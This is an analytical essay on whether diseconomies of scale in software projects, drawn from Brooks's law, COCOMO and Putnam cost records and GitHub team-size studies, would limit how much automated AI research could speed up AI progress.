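# Do the limits on scaling software projects constrain the acceleration of automated AI research?

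## Software projects, AI research and the question of scale

Large computer programs tend to cost more per line than small ones, and large programming teams tend to produce less per person. Economists call this rise in unit cost a diseconomy of scale. Software managers have complained about it for more than fifty years and still disagree about how big it is and what causes it.

The question now also matters for AI, because AI companies are handing more and more of their research to AI systems. Some researchers expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once those systems can do all of it, because a company could then run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. But building AI largely consists of writing and running software. If large software projects waste most of the resources put into them, a very large number of AI researchers may get much less done than one would expect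 from their number.

### Why a change in one place breaks another

A codebase is all of a program's source code, along with its tests and settings. Codebases range from a few hundred lines to millions. Programmers divide a codebase into parts that depend on each other. One part may call another, read a file in the format that another writes, or work only while some setting keeps the value an engineer gave it years ago. Nobody writes down all of these dependencies. A programmer who changes how one module stores dates can break the billing module without opening it.

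Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a good example in *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own AI development. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging flag.

Fred Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, tried to quantify this. Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, a large IBM operating system, and he estimated that a component of a larger system costs at least three times as much as a stand-alone program that does the same job. Much of the extra cost is for testing the component in combination with the others, because the number of combinations grows rapidly as components are added. Brooks also put the chance that a repair introduces a new defect at 20 to 50 percent, partly because the repairer sees the local failure and misses its distant effects. At those rates, removing one defect takes between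 1.25 and 2 repairs on average, including repairs of any new defects introduced along the way. These are a manager's rules of thumb from the era of punched cards, so the exact figures deserve little weight today.

### Brooks's law

The same book contains a famous sentence about software management: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, but he had reasons for it.

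Newcomers need training, and the people who can train them are the people who were doing the work. Some tasks also do not divide at all. Debugging is often like this, because a programmer may have to fix one fault before the next one shows itself, and extra programmers can only watch. Then there is talk. If every part of a job needs separate coordination with every other part, a team of n people has

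n(n − 1) / 2

pairs who must keep each other informed. Five people make 10 pairs, ten people make 45, and fifty people make 1,225. Suppose each pair needs one hour a week. In the team of five, everyone spends four hours a week talking. In the team of fifty, everyone spends 49 hours, which is more than a working week, and nobody writes any code. All this dividing, explaining, reviewing and merging is coordination cost.

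In an example from Brooks, three people have four months to do a job of 12 person-months (a person-month is the work one person does in a month). The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people do project work that month, and seven person-months remain. Redividing the job among five people also discards some finished work and lengthens testing, so the five have one month to do more than seven person-months of work. The project will finish about as late as if the manager had added no one.

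The pair formula is easy to abuse. It holds only where everything really does depend on everything else, and managers go to great lengths to avoid that, with hierarchies, fixed interfaces and separate teams. So 1,225 is the worst case for pairwise talk among fifty people. (Meetings of three or four people can make matters worse still.)

Brooks's law is compatible with using big teams. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and the project took roughly 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks considered how long a team of ten excellent programmers would have taken. He assumed that each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and that needing less communication made the team another seven times as productive. It would still have needed ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete. An organization in a hurry will accept much lower productivity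 per person to get a result sooner, and an AI company with spare copies of its best model would presumably do the same.

### Automated AI research and the feedback loop

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of the people who design, run and interpret machine learning experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides that work between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The candidates to replace both are AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through many steps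 towards a goal.

As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the new code at Anthropic, and they match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified. People still choose most of the goals, and reviewing AI-written code could become the bottleneck if they cannot read it as fast as AI produces it.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting a runaway process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones again. Good concluded, in a passage that Toner and colleagues quote, that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human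 intelligence left far behind.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises support the claim that machines would keep improving machines, but they don't establish how fast. Each generation might take longer to design than the last, or bring a smaller gain.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how fast AI would progress if only the software improved and the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. It argues that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. These AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would produce more capable AI researchers on the same chips, and the cycle would repeat. Diminishing returns would slow progress, because researchers make the easy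 improvements first. If the feedback loop outweighed the diminishing returns, progress would accelerate without more or better chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought concluded that this could plausibly happen. The experts at the Georgetown workshop reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will settle the question, since the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

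### The objection from scale

In an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI progress would go if a company had a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researcher.

A reader of Brooks might argue that a million researchers would make progress hardly faster than a thousand. A thousand researchers form about half a million pairs and a million form about 500 billion, so a thousandfold increase in researchers brings a millionfold increase in possible conversations. The researchers also add code to a shared codebase, and the more code there is, the more the next change can break. Past some point, the extra researchers would spend their time coordinating with each other and dealing with problems in the codebase.

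Duplicated effort is a further problem for research but not for ordinary production, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the workers, land and machines behind a physical product at least doubles output, because the new workers can repeat what the old ones do. But two research teams that repeat each other's work make only one discovery between them. Copies of a single AI model are especially prone to this, since they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

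Some steps also have to wait for others. In Trammell's example, engineers want to double the productivity of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and repeat the process. Trammell infers that there is a parallelization ceiling at any given time, which is the maximum research effort that current tools allow to be used productively at once. He does not think this rules out an explosion. Better tools raise the ceiling, and AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the old ones know.

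Writers disagree on whether Brooks's lessons apply to AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claimed that AI had overcome the diminishing returns of adding programmers. By contrast, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an "AI-era Brooks's Law", under which people who each direct a set of agents produce so much that their colleagues are overwhelmed with integration work, and better agents make this worse. The same paper predicts that five engineers with frontier agents could match fifty without them, so its argument is against large human teams, and its law would need reworking for a laboratory with no people in it. Wes McKinney, a software developer who builds with agents daily, reports that his agents start to have trouble with their own code at around 100,000 lines, and that agents at the company Posit struggle much more in codebases of over a million.

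### Three relations that are easy to confuse

These writers address different things. McKinney complains about the size of a program, *Fortune* and *The Novelty Bottleneck* discuss the number of workers, and Trammell discusses how fast knowledge advances. Each involves a separate relation between an input and an output, and each relation can have its own exponent.

An exponent describes how one quantity changes when another is multiplied. The team exponent describes how a team's output changes with the number of people on it. If the exponent is 0.5, a team with ten times the people produces 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the output. The larger team gets more done, but its output per person is about two thirds lower. Each new person adds as much as the existing members if the exponent is 1, while output per person falls as the team grows if the exponent is below 1.

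| Team exponent | Output with 10 times the people | Output with 1,000 times the people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | about 250 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | about 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | about 2 times |

The right-hand column covers the step from a thousand researchers to a million. Even at an exponent of 0.5, which is a severe diseconomy of scale, the million get 32 times as much done as the thousand. For the million to achieve "little more", large teams would have to be far less efficient than that, with an exponent near 0.1 or a curve that flattens out altogether.

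The effort needed to write a program grows as the program's size raised to some power, the size exponent, and a diseconomy of scale appears when that exponent is above 1. With an illustrative exponent of 1.1, a program ten times as large takes about 12.6 times the effort, or 26 percent more per line. Even a lone programmer could face this diseconomy, because a larger program has more parts that can interfere with each other. It would hamper AI research only to the extent that the research needs ever larger programs, and a better training method may take only a few dozen lines.

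Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how research progress responds to research effort. Economists describe this relation with a research exponent, λ (lambda), the power to which the research effort at one time is raised to give the rate of progress. The exponent accounts for duplicated discoveries and dead ends as well as coordination, and a count of lines of code cannot substitute for it. Growth models use a separate parameter for the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances, which would slow even a researcher working alone.

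### Amdahl's law

If the exponent is constant and above zero, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard growth model has this feature and that it cannot be right, because even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, so they could not make infinite software progress in five minutes.

Computer designers have a formula for the waiting. Its origin is a paper by Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, who was defending faster single processors against the fashion for wiring many together. As UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university teaching page, sets it out, P is the share of a job that can run in parallel and N is the number of processors. The greatest possible speedup is then

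S(N) = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

and as N grows, S tends to 1/(1 − P).

If researchers take the place of processors and 90 percent of a project divides perfectly among them, ten researchers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one. A thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and a million about 10 times as fast. This is the simplest form of the objection from scale. Even if the researchers never quarrel or misunderstand one another, the speedup is limited because a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence.

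The result depends heavily on that tenth. If only one part in a thousand is sequential, a thousand researchers give a speedup of about 500 and a million give about 1,000. The formula also assumes a fixed job, whereas a laboratory with a million researchers could start many more projects. It also leaves out how fast each researcher works. AI researchers that think thirty times as fast as people would get through sequential thinking thirty times as fast, but they would wait just as long for a training run to end.

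## Project cost records: how effort and time grow with program size

Software contractors have to quote a price before the program exists, so they and their customers keep records of the size, person-months of effort and duration of finished projects. These records are the oldest evidence on the size exponent. They also provide evidence on how far extra people can shorten a project, which matters more than the exponent to a company that plans to run a million AI researchers at once.

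### Fitting a curve to finished projects

A cost model usually starts from the assumption that effort equals a constant times size to some power. Taking logarithms turns that curve into a straight line:

ln(effort) = ln(a) + b × ln(size)

An analyst plots each finished project as a point and finds the line that passes closest to the points. The line's slope, b, is the size exponent.

The best-known model of this kind is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm gave an exponent of 1.05 to "organic" projects, where a team does familiar work under loose requirements, so a program ten times as large takes about 11 times the effort. "Embedded" projects, where the software has to meet rigid requirements and fit particular hardware, got 1.20, or about 16 times the effort. An intermediate class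 got 1.12, or about 13 times. Boehm (2012), in *Software Intensive Systems Data Quality and Estimation Research*, noted that the cost models in use on US defense projects still generally had this form, with extra multipliers for the project's circumstances.

The later version, COCOMO II, replaces the three classes with a sliding scale. In the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), the equation is

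effort = 2.94 × size^E × multipliers

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines. The center fitted the constants to 161 projects. Each scale factor runs from zero, at the best rating, up to a maximum at the worst.

| Scale factor | What gives a bad rating | Worst value | Nominal value | Can management change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
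| Precedentedness | The organization has built nothing similar | 6.20 | 3.72 | Mostly not |
| Development flexibility | Rigid requirements and interfaces | 5.07 | 3.04 | Mostly not |
| Architecture and risk resolution | Little design work up front, serious open risks | 7.07 | 4.24 | Yes |
| Team cohesion | Customers, users and developers with conflicting aims | 5.48 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Process maturity | Improvised ways of working | 7.80 | 4.68 | Yes |

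The nominal values add up to about 19, so E is about 1.10. With all multipliers at 1, a program of 100,000 lines then takes 465 person-months and a program of 1,000,000 lines takes about 5,850, or 12.6 times as many. Output falls from 215 lines per person-month to 171. (The manual's own worked example uses 1.15, which it describes as typical of an average large project.)

The exponent ranges from 0.91, an economy of scale, with the best rating on every factor to 1.226 with the worst. Across that range, the effort for the 100,000-line program rises from 194 person-months to 832. At a million lines the gap widens, from roughly 1,600 person-months to 14,000.

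Most of that range comes from the three factors that managers control. If a project has ordinary novelty and flexibility but perfect scores on the other three factors, its exponent is 0.98, so effort grows slightly more slowly than size. The USC Center for Software Engineering warns that economies of scale are generally hard to achieve, and few organizations score perfectly on any factor. Still, the model offers little support for the idea that big programs must take more effort per line regardless of who writes them. A codebase for machine learning research would presumably rate badly on precedent and well on flexibility, and those two ratings would roughly cancel in the equation.

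### Calendar time and the cost of hurrying

COCOMO II has a second equation, for the schedule:

months = 3.67 × effort^F, where F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91)

At nominal settings, F is about 0.32. The 100,000-line program takes 26 months with an average of 18 people, and the million-line program takes 58 months with about 100. The larger program has ten times the code but takes only 2.2 times as long, because 5.6 times as many people work on it.

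The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes the diseconomy of scale partly to communication within the team and partly to the work of integrating the program's parts. A lone programmer would face only the integration work, but large programs in the records come with large teams, so the size exponent does not separate the two causes.

In COCOMO II, cutting the schedule to 85 percent of nominal raises effort by 14 percent, and cutting it to 75 percent raises effort by 43 percent. Extending the schedule beyond nominal does not reduce effort. Team size has to grow by more than effort because the team also has less time. Reaching 85 percent of the nominal schedule takes 34 percent more people and increases speed by 18 percent, a team exponent of about 0.55. Going from 85 to 75 percent takes a further 42 percent more people and increases speed by a further 13 percent, a team exponent of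 about 0.36.

The manual's table of ratings ends at 75 percent. That may be the limit on how fast a project can go, or it may be that too few of the 161 project teams had tried to go faster.

Lawrence Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, argued for something much closer to a wall. Putnam had studied several hundred medium and large projects and arrived at what he called the software equation:

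size = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

Here K is the effort over the program's whole life in person-years, t is the development time in years, and C stands for the state of the technology. Development takes a fixed share of K, about 40 percent. Solving for effort gives

K = (size / C)^3 / t^4

so halving the time multiplies the effort by 16. The team would have to be 32 times as large, because it has half as long to put in 16 times the work. In other words speed grows only as the fifth root of team size, a team exponent of 0.2, and a thousand times as many people would finish about four times as fast.

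In Putnam's worked case, a system of about 98,000 statements takes 23.6 person-years if the customer allows two years. Finishing ten weeks earlier, in 1.81 years, takes 35.4 person-years. Allowing 2.21 years reduces the effort to 15.9 person-years.

The 1.81 years is also the minimum time. Putnam found that the ratio K/t^3, which he took as a measure of how many major tasks a project runs at once, stays below a limit that depends on the type of system and is 15 for a stand-alone system. Combined with the software equation, this limit implies that effort on projects that run as fast as possible grows as size to the power 9/7, or about 1.29, and that the minimum time grows as size to the power 3/7. QSM, the estimation company that Putnam founded, still states that adding people, however many, cannot shorten a project below its minimum time. Putnam blamed managers who ran tasks in parallel when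 one depended on another because they believed software was like manufacturing.

The power differs from model to model, as an article in Communications of the ACM notes. Cutting a schedule to 75 percent multiplies effort by 3.2 under Putnam's fourth-power law, but by 1.43 under COCOMO II. Putnam's original evidence came mostly from projects at US Army commands, which used similar, rather inefficient methods. In 1984 his company looked for confirmation in a database of 750 projects and found powers of 4.2 and 3.6. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* reports that S. D. Conte and two co-authors then pointed out that this test was circular, because the company had grouped the projects by a productivity score calculated from the fourth-power law. Putnam conceded the point.

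The company then sorted projects by team size alone. For programs of around 100,000 lines, teams that peaked at 20 or more people used 178 person-months on average, and teams of five or fewer used 24.5. The large teams took 8.9 months and the small ones 9.1, so about seven times the effort appeared to save about six days.

European records show much the same pattern. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects*, fitted effort to both program size in lines and peak team size. At a given program size, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to team size (the exponent was 0.99). Since effort is roughly people multiplied by months, projects with twice the people took about as long as others of the same size.

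The extra people may still have helped, because managers don't assign teams at random, and a manager who expects trouble asks for more staff. Briand and colleagues' results hint at this. When they also allowed for demands on reliability, speed and memory, the power on team size fell from 0.99 to 0.74, at which doubling the team would cut the time by about 16 percent. That is a team exponent of roughly 0.26, not far from Putnam's 0.2. This evidence is weak, because only 40 projects had complete data and the margins of error on the two powers overlap.

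Even so, the schedule evidence implies a much tighter limit on parallel work than the size exponent does. Suppose an AI company gains a thousand times as much research labor. An exponent of 1.10 would hardly slow it, because a codebase ten times as large takes 26 percent more effort per line, which the company could easily supply. But under Putnam's trade-off, the thousandfold increase makes a given project only four times as fast, and once the project reaches its minimum time, adding workers doesn't shorten it further.

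Both claims require a long extrapolation. The COCOMO II compression figures cover less than a doubling of team size, and Putnam's case covers an increase of about two thirds. The minimum times are also for human teams, and AI agents that think faster than people would shorten them.

### Records that show no diseconomy

Several sets of records contradict COCOMO on the size exponent. The course note *COCOMO* reports that Walston and Felix, working from IBM projects in 1977, got 0.91, which means a program ten times as large takes only 8.1 times the effort. Briand and colleagues got 0.73 for 64 space and military projects, a statistically significant economy of scale in the kind of work where Boehm's exponents were highest.

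The largest of these data sets comes from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which collects records that software developers volunteer. Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018), in *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, analyzed 989 new programs and 1,570 enhancements from this data set. They measured size in function points, which count the inputs, outputs, queries and files that a program handles, as its users see them. They could not obtain a statistically significant model relating effort to size for all new programs together or for all enhancements together. After splitting the projects by programming language, business area, architecture and use of development tools, they reported 20 groups in which size explained at least half the variation in effort.

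In 14 of the 20 groups, the confidence interval for the exponent includes 1, so the data are consistent with an economy of scale, a diseconomy or neither. Five groups show an economy, including new programs in Java (0.77) and Visual Basic (0.88). Only enhancements to programs in PL/I, an old IBM language, show a diseconomy (1.19). The 20 results are not independent, because the same project can count once under its language and again under its architecture.

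Researchers had argued over the same question since the 1980s, and Briand and colleagues recount the main positions. Rajiv Banker and Chris Kemerer looked at nine data sets and found both economies and diseconomies of scale. They thought each organization had a most productive project size, with cost per line rising on either side of it. Barbara Kitchenham examined 12 data sets and concluded that effort was roughly proportional to size, since most exponents did not differ significantly from 1. Qing Hu found that a curve with a squared term fitted nine data sets best. Briand and colleagues objected that Hu had left extreme projects in the data and pooled records that counted effort and lines differently. The squared term made no significant difference in their own data.

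*Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development* (Comstock, Jiang and Davies, 2011) reported that there was still no agreement on whether productivity rises or falls as software projects grow. Its analysis of the ISBSG data partly supported both views, since productivity rose strongly with project size and fell about as strongly with team size. Lavazza and colleagues found this hard to interpret because the size of a program largely determines the size of its team. But the distinction is useful for AI. If communication among people is what lowers productivity, a large program need not take disproportionate effort for workers who can write it with a small team.

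Reviews of the wider literature, however, tend to support a diseconomy of scale. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) cites Duarte's review of 99 publications, in which he found that project size had a significant negative effect on productivity and team size a moderate one.

### Two exponents from the same data

Some of this disagreement comes from the fitting and has little to do with software. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, point out that an analyst can predict effort from size or predict size from effort. If every project lay exactly on the line, both methods would give the same exponent. When the points scatter, they differ:

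(exponent from predicting effort) = r² × (exponent from predicting size)

where r is the correlation between log effort and log size. If r is 0.8 and the two quantities are equally spread out, which is not unusual for software projects, the first method gives an exponent of 0.80 and the second gives 1.25. One analyst reports an economy of scale and the other a diseconomy, from the same spreadsheet.

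Jørgensen and Kitchenham predicted effort from size, and size from effort, on ten data sets. The first method never produced a significant diseconomy of scale, and the second never produced a significant economy of scale. In one data set, switching from the first method to the second turned a significant economy into a significant diseconomy. Software researchers nearly always predict effort from size, so their results lean towards economies.

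This bias arises because random errors in the measured size flatten the fitted line. Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, then added random errors of about 10 percent to both. The fitted exponent was 0.8 instead of 1. It fell to 0.55 when they dropped the quarter of projects with the least effort, as a database with a minimum effort for entry would do. The simulated programs varied only twofold in size, which exaggerates the effect, but the errors are realistic. In one experiment, two people who counted the function points of the same program typically differed by 12 percent.

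The same formula weakens the contrary evidence. Size explained 42 percent of the variation in the European projects, so predicting size from effort would raise their exponent from 0.73 to about 1.74. The ISBSG exponent for Java would rise from 0.77 to about 1.1. If random error were the only problem, the true exponent would lie between the two figures in each case. For the European projects, that range is too wide to be useful.

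COCOMO's exponents also come from predicting effort, so by this reasoning they would, if anything, be too low. Jørgensen and Kitchenham don't draw that conclusion. They advise against using fitted exponents as evidence of economies or diseconomies of scale at all, and recommend controlled experiments and close study of individual projects instead.

### Whether size is the cause

Even if the exponent in the records is 1.10, it doesn't follow that making a program larger makes each line take more effort, because large projects also differ in kind. COCOMO II has a multiplier for reliability and complexity, and going from a nominal rating to "very high" raises effort by 91 percent. Suppose effort is exactly proportional to size, but million-line programs are typically rated very high and 100,000-line programs nominal. An analyst who ignored the ratings would find an exponent of 1.28, and all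 of the apparent extra effort per line would come from the kind of program. COCOMO II's multipliers are meant to correct for this, but they can only correct for differences that someone rated.

Omitting a variable from the equation can lower or raise the exponent, and so can adding one. In a Canadian data set that Jørgensen and Kitchenham reanalyzed, adding project duration lowered the exponent from 0.94 to 0.71.

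Lines of code are a poor measure of output. By the conversion rates in the COCOMO II manual, the same functionality takes 53 lines in Java and 128 in C, so C programmers may look more productive only because they write more lines. An AI agent that wrote twice as much code as necessary would likewise look twice as productive. The count also depends on how reused code is treated. One commercial model that Boehm describes counts an adapted line as 0.7 of a new line and an unchanged reused line as 0.1. A program with 20,000 new lines, 30,000 adapted lines and 50,000 unchanged reused lines then has a size of 46,000, less than half the simple count of 100,000. Boehm's team also found that productivity in US defense records varied so widely that estimates based on them were highly variable, and that the reporting forms defined some of the data ambiguously.

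Function points avoid some of these problems, but the ISBSG projects measured that way are mostly small. The median new program has 322 function points, which would be about 17,000 lines of Java. Lavazza and colleagues also excluded projects over 150,000 person-hours, and the nominal million-line project in COCOMO II would take about six times that much effort. Their results are therefore weak evidence about very large codebases, but they do show that factors other than size matter a great deal. The median project in Microsoft Access delivered almost ten times as many function points per hour as the median project in C#, a far bigger difference than any plausible exponent would produce between a small program and a large one.

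Failed projects are missing too. The European Space Agency collected its data by asking suppliers whether their projects were nearing completion, which excludes canceled projects. Lavazza and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only well-organized projects report to ISBSG. If large projects fail more often than small ones, the true diseconomy of scale is larger than the recorded one. As a hypothetical example, if organizations canceled a third of their million-line projects and a tenth of their 100,000-line projects, in each case after spending the full budget, counting the wasted work would add 35 percent to the relative cost of a line in the larger programs. That is more than the 26 percent that the nominal exponent implies.

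## Repository studies: how output per developer changes with team size

A code repository keeps every change to a project, with its author and time, so a researcher can follow one team as it grows and see how its output changes. A cost record gives only a few totals for a finished project. The studies use GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. Most of the projects that outsiders can read there are open source, so anyone may propose changes, and many contributors are unpaid. Changes are recorded as commits, which are sets of edits that a developer saves together and can range from one character to a thousand files.

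Some of these studies report total output and others report output per person, which gives total output when multiplied by team size. If output per person is proportional to team size to the power −0.3, total output is proportional to team size to the power 0.7, and the team exponent is 0.7. Researchers call a project superlinear if its team exponent is above 1 and sublinear if it is below 1.

### Two opposite answers

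Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, divided the histories of 164 open-source projects, each with between 5 and 1,678 contributors, into five-day windows and counted the commits and active developers in each window. They then fitted a power law relating commits to active developers over periods of 250 days (50 windows). The average exponent was about 4/3, which means that doubling the number of active developers multiplies output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5.

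They offered two explanations. One commit can prompt another, for example by containing a bug that someone else fixes, and this happens more often when many people are around. The other explanation concerns unusual individuals. A few people do most of the work in a typical project, and a larger group is likelier to include one of them. Suppose the share of people who make more than r commits falls roughly as 1/r^μ. If μ is below 1, the biggest contributors dominate the total, and output grows as team size to the power 1/μ. For Apache, μ is about 0.92, which gives an exponent of only 1.09, so the luck of finding a star explains a small part of the 1.5. (A team made of copies of one AI model would gain nothing from it.)

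Measuring the exponent this way compares busy weeks with quiet weeks in the same project. Before a release, more people contribute and each probably does more, which could push the exponent above 1 even if the developers were slowing each other down.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, reached the opposite conclusion. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had workers pull on a rope together and found that each person achieved less as the group grew, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. He blamed mainly poor coordination, though he also thought people might be less motivated in a group.

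Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 of the 100 projects that GitHub users had copied most often, each with at least 50 active developers over its history. They measured weekly output by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version of a file into the next. They counted a developer as part of the team if he or she had committed in the past 295 days, because a developer who goes longer than that without committing has less than a 10 percent chance of returning.

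In all 58 projects, output per person fell as the team grew. Across the projects combined, it fell as team size to the power −0.86, which leaves a team exponent of 0.14 for total output. Doubling the team then adds about 10 percent to total output. If AI research worked like this, a million researchers would get only about 2.6 times as much done as a thousand.

Much of this decline, though, comes from team members who commit nothing in a given week. Scholtes and colleagues also divided output by the number of people who had committed that week, and this ratio fell more slowly, as team size to the power −0.36. Together the two slopes imply that the number of people committing in a given week grows roughly as the square root of team size. When a team quadruples, about twice as many people commit each week, and total output rises by about 21 percent. A company that runs AI agents decides how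 many of them are working, so it would avoid the part of the decline caused by inactivity, but output per working agent might still fall.

The exponents also varied widely between projects. Among the large projects that the model fitted well, output per member scaled as team size raised to powers ranging from −0.12 to about −1.9. The steepest fall was in a project called ZF2, whose exponent of about −1.9 means that total output fell as the team grew. Either ZF2 is an extreme example of Brooks's law, or something inflated its output early on, when the team was small.

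The two groups also disagreed about whether to count commits. Scholtes and colleagues argued that every active developer, by definition, makes at least one commit, so the number of commits has to grow at least in proportion to the number of developers. They added that developers in large teams split their work into smaller commits to avoid conflicts.

### The reply, and small groups

Maillart and Sornette (2019), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, rejected the argument about a minimum of one commit with an example. The busiest of five developers makes 10 commits and the others make fewer, in proportion to 1 over the square root of their rank, for a total of 32. Twenty-five developers on the same pattern make 86, so five times as many developers make only 2.7 times as many commits. The example is sound. The minimum of one commit would also be a poor explanation of the 2014 result, because it can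 hide a decline in output per person but cannot by itself produce an exponent above 1.

Maillart and Sornette replied mainly that the samples differed. Of their 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, and the other study had left such projects out. They now limited the superlinear result to groups of at most 30 to 50 people working at the same time. The 2014 paper had set the limit at 30 to 40 developers in total, which is a much smaller project. Above the new limit, they found that the exponent was around 1 or less. So even the more optimistic side in this dispute does not predict that output per developer would rise with team size in a team of thousands.

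*Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2019) covers many more small groups, with data on 2 million GitHub users and 4.7 million repositories. The study counted pushes (uploads of one or more commits) during each repository's first three months and excluded groups of more than 20 people. Work per member grew as group size to the power 0.28, a team exponent of 1.28. Members of two-person groups made about 15 pushes each, and members of ten-person groups made about 22. The gain faded above about ten people.

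Murić and colleagues compared the same user's work in groups of different sizes, to rule out the possibility that larger groups attract harder workers. A person made about four more pushes for each extra collaborator in groups of one to six, and about one more in groups of 15 to 20.

The analysis adjusts for differences between people but only partly for differences between projects. A project that its members care about will attract more people and more work from each of them, and the analysis adjusts for popularity only through the number of users following a repository. People who belong to several projects may also be moving effort from a small group to a large one, so that the large group gains what the small one loses. An AI agent that already works nonstop on its assigned task couldn't shift effort this way. Someone who shares code with colleagues also has a reason to push it more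 often than someone who works alone.

### 201 projects across the range of team sizes

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why researchers using similar data had reached opposite conclusions. The paper is not independent of the earlier work, since Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer all contributed to it, but its sample is by far the most carefully chosen.

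Gote and colleagues began with 125 million repositories and removed those that didn't suit the study, including personal projects, short-lived projects, copies and repositories that do not hold software. About 1.8 million, or 1.4 percent, were left. Most of those have tiny teams, so a random sample would contain hardly any large ones. The researchers therefore sorted the active projects into ten bands by team size, from 2–4 people up to 872–1,711, with each band covering teams about twice as large as the one before. They drew 28 projects from each band, then removed duplicates and anything that turned out not to be an active software project. That left 201 projects, with more than 100,000 developers and over 3 million commits.

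For each 42-week window, they counted everyone who had changed any code as part of the team, and they measured output in eight ways. Three measure only the size of the changes, in commits, edited lines and edited characters. The other five are calculated from the code itself: lines of code without comments, tokens (the words and symbols of a programming language), functions, the number of separate paths through the code, and "Halstead effort", a formula based on how many symbols the code uses and how varied they are. They also counted removed code as output, because a good simplification can make a program shorter. Six of the eight measures correlated with each other at above 0.9, while commits and Halstead effort correlated with the rest at 0.7 to 0.8.

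When team size was the only explanatory variable, output per person scaled as team size raised to a power between −0.20 and −0.34, depending on the measure. The team exponent is therefore 0.66 to 0.80, and doubling a team cuts output per person by 13 to 21 percent.

Gote and colleagues then added two controls. One is the average number of colleagues whose code a developer edits. The other is the share of a developer's edits that change other people's code. With both held fixed, doubling a team cuts output per person by 22 to 30 percent. Twice as many people at 78 percent of the output each produce 1.56 times as much in total, and at 70 percent each they produce 1.40 times as much. The team exponents follow from

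2^0.64 = 1.56

2^0.49 = 1.40

so the range is 0.49 to 0.64. That is close to the 0.55 that COCOMO II implies for a mildly rushed schedule.

These lower exponents apply only when the number of colleagues whose code each developer edits is held fixed. Developers in larger teams edited the code of more colleagues, at least up to teams of about 50, and developers who edited more colleagues' code produced more. Holding that number fixed removes this advantage from larger teams, so the decline in output per developer is steeper. A manager who doubles a team does not hold it fixed, so 0.66 to 0.80 is the better guide to what happens when a team grows and its working habits change with it.

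The control is also a problem because the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits depends partly on how much that developer edits. Touching the code of five colleagues takes a lot of editing in a team of eight, but only a few scattered edits in a team of 300. Comparing teams whose developers edit the code of the same number of colleagues therefore tends to match very busy small teams with ordinary large ones, which makes the large ones look less productive than they are.

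The choice between the two ranges of exponents makes a big difference for large increases in team size. For a thousandfold increase, which is slightly more than the span from the smallest team in the sample to the largest, exponents of 0.49 to 0.64 give about 30 to 83 times the output, while exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 give about 95 to 250 times.

Neither range predicts much about an individual project. Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in output per person, and on one measure small teams differed from each other by a factor of about ten thousand.

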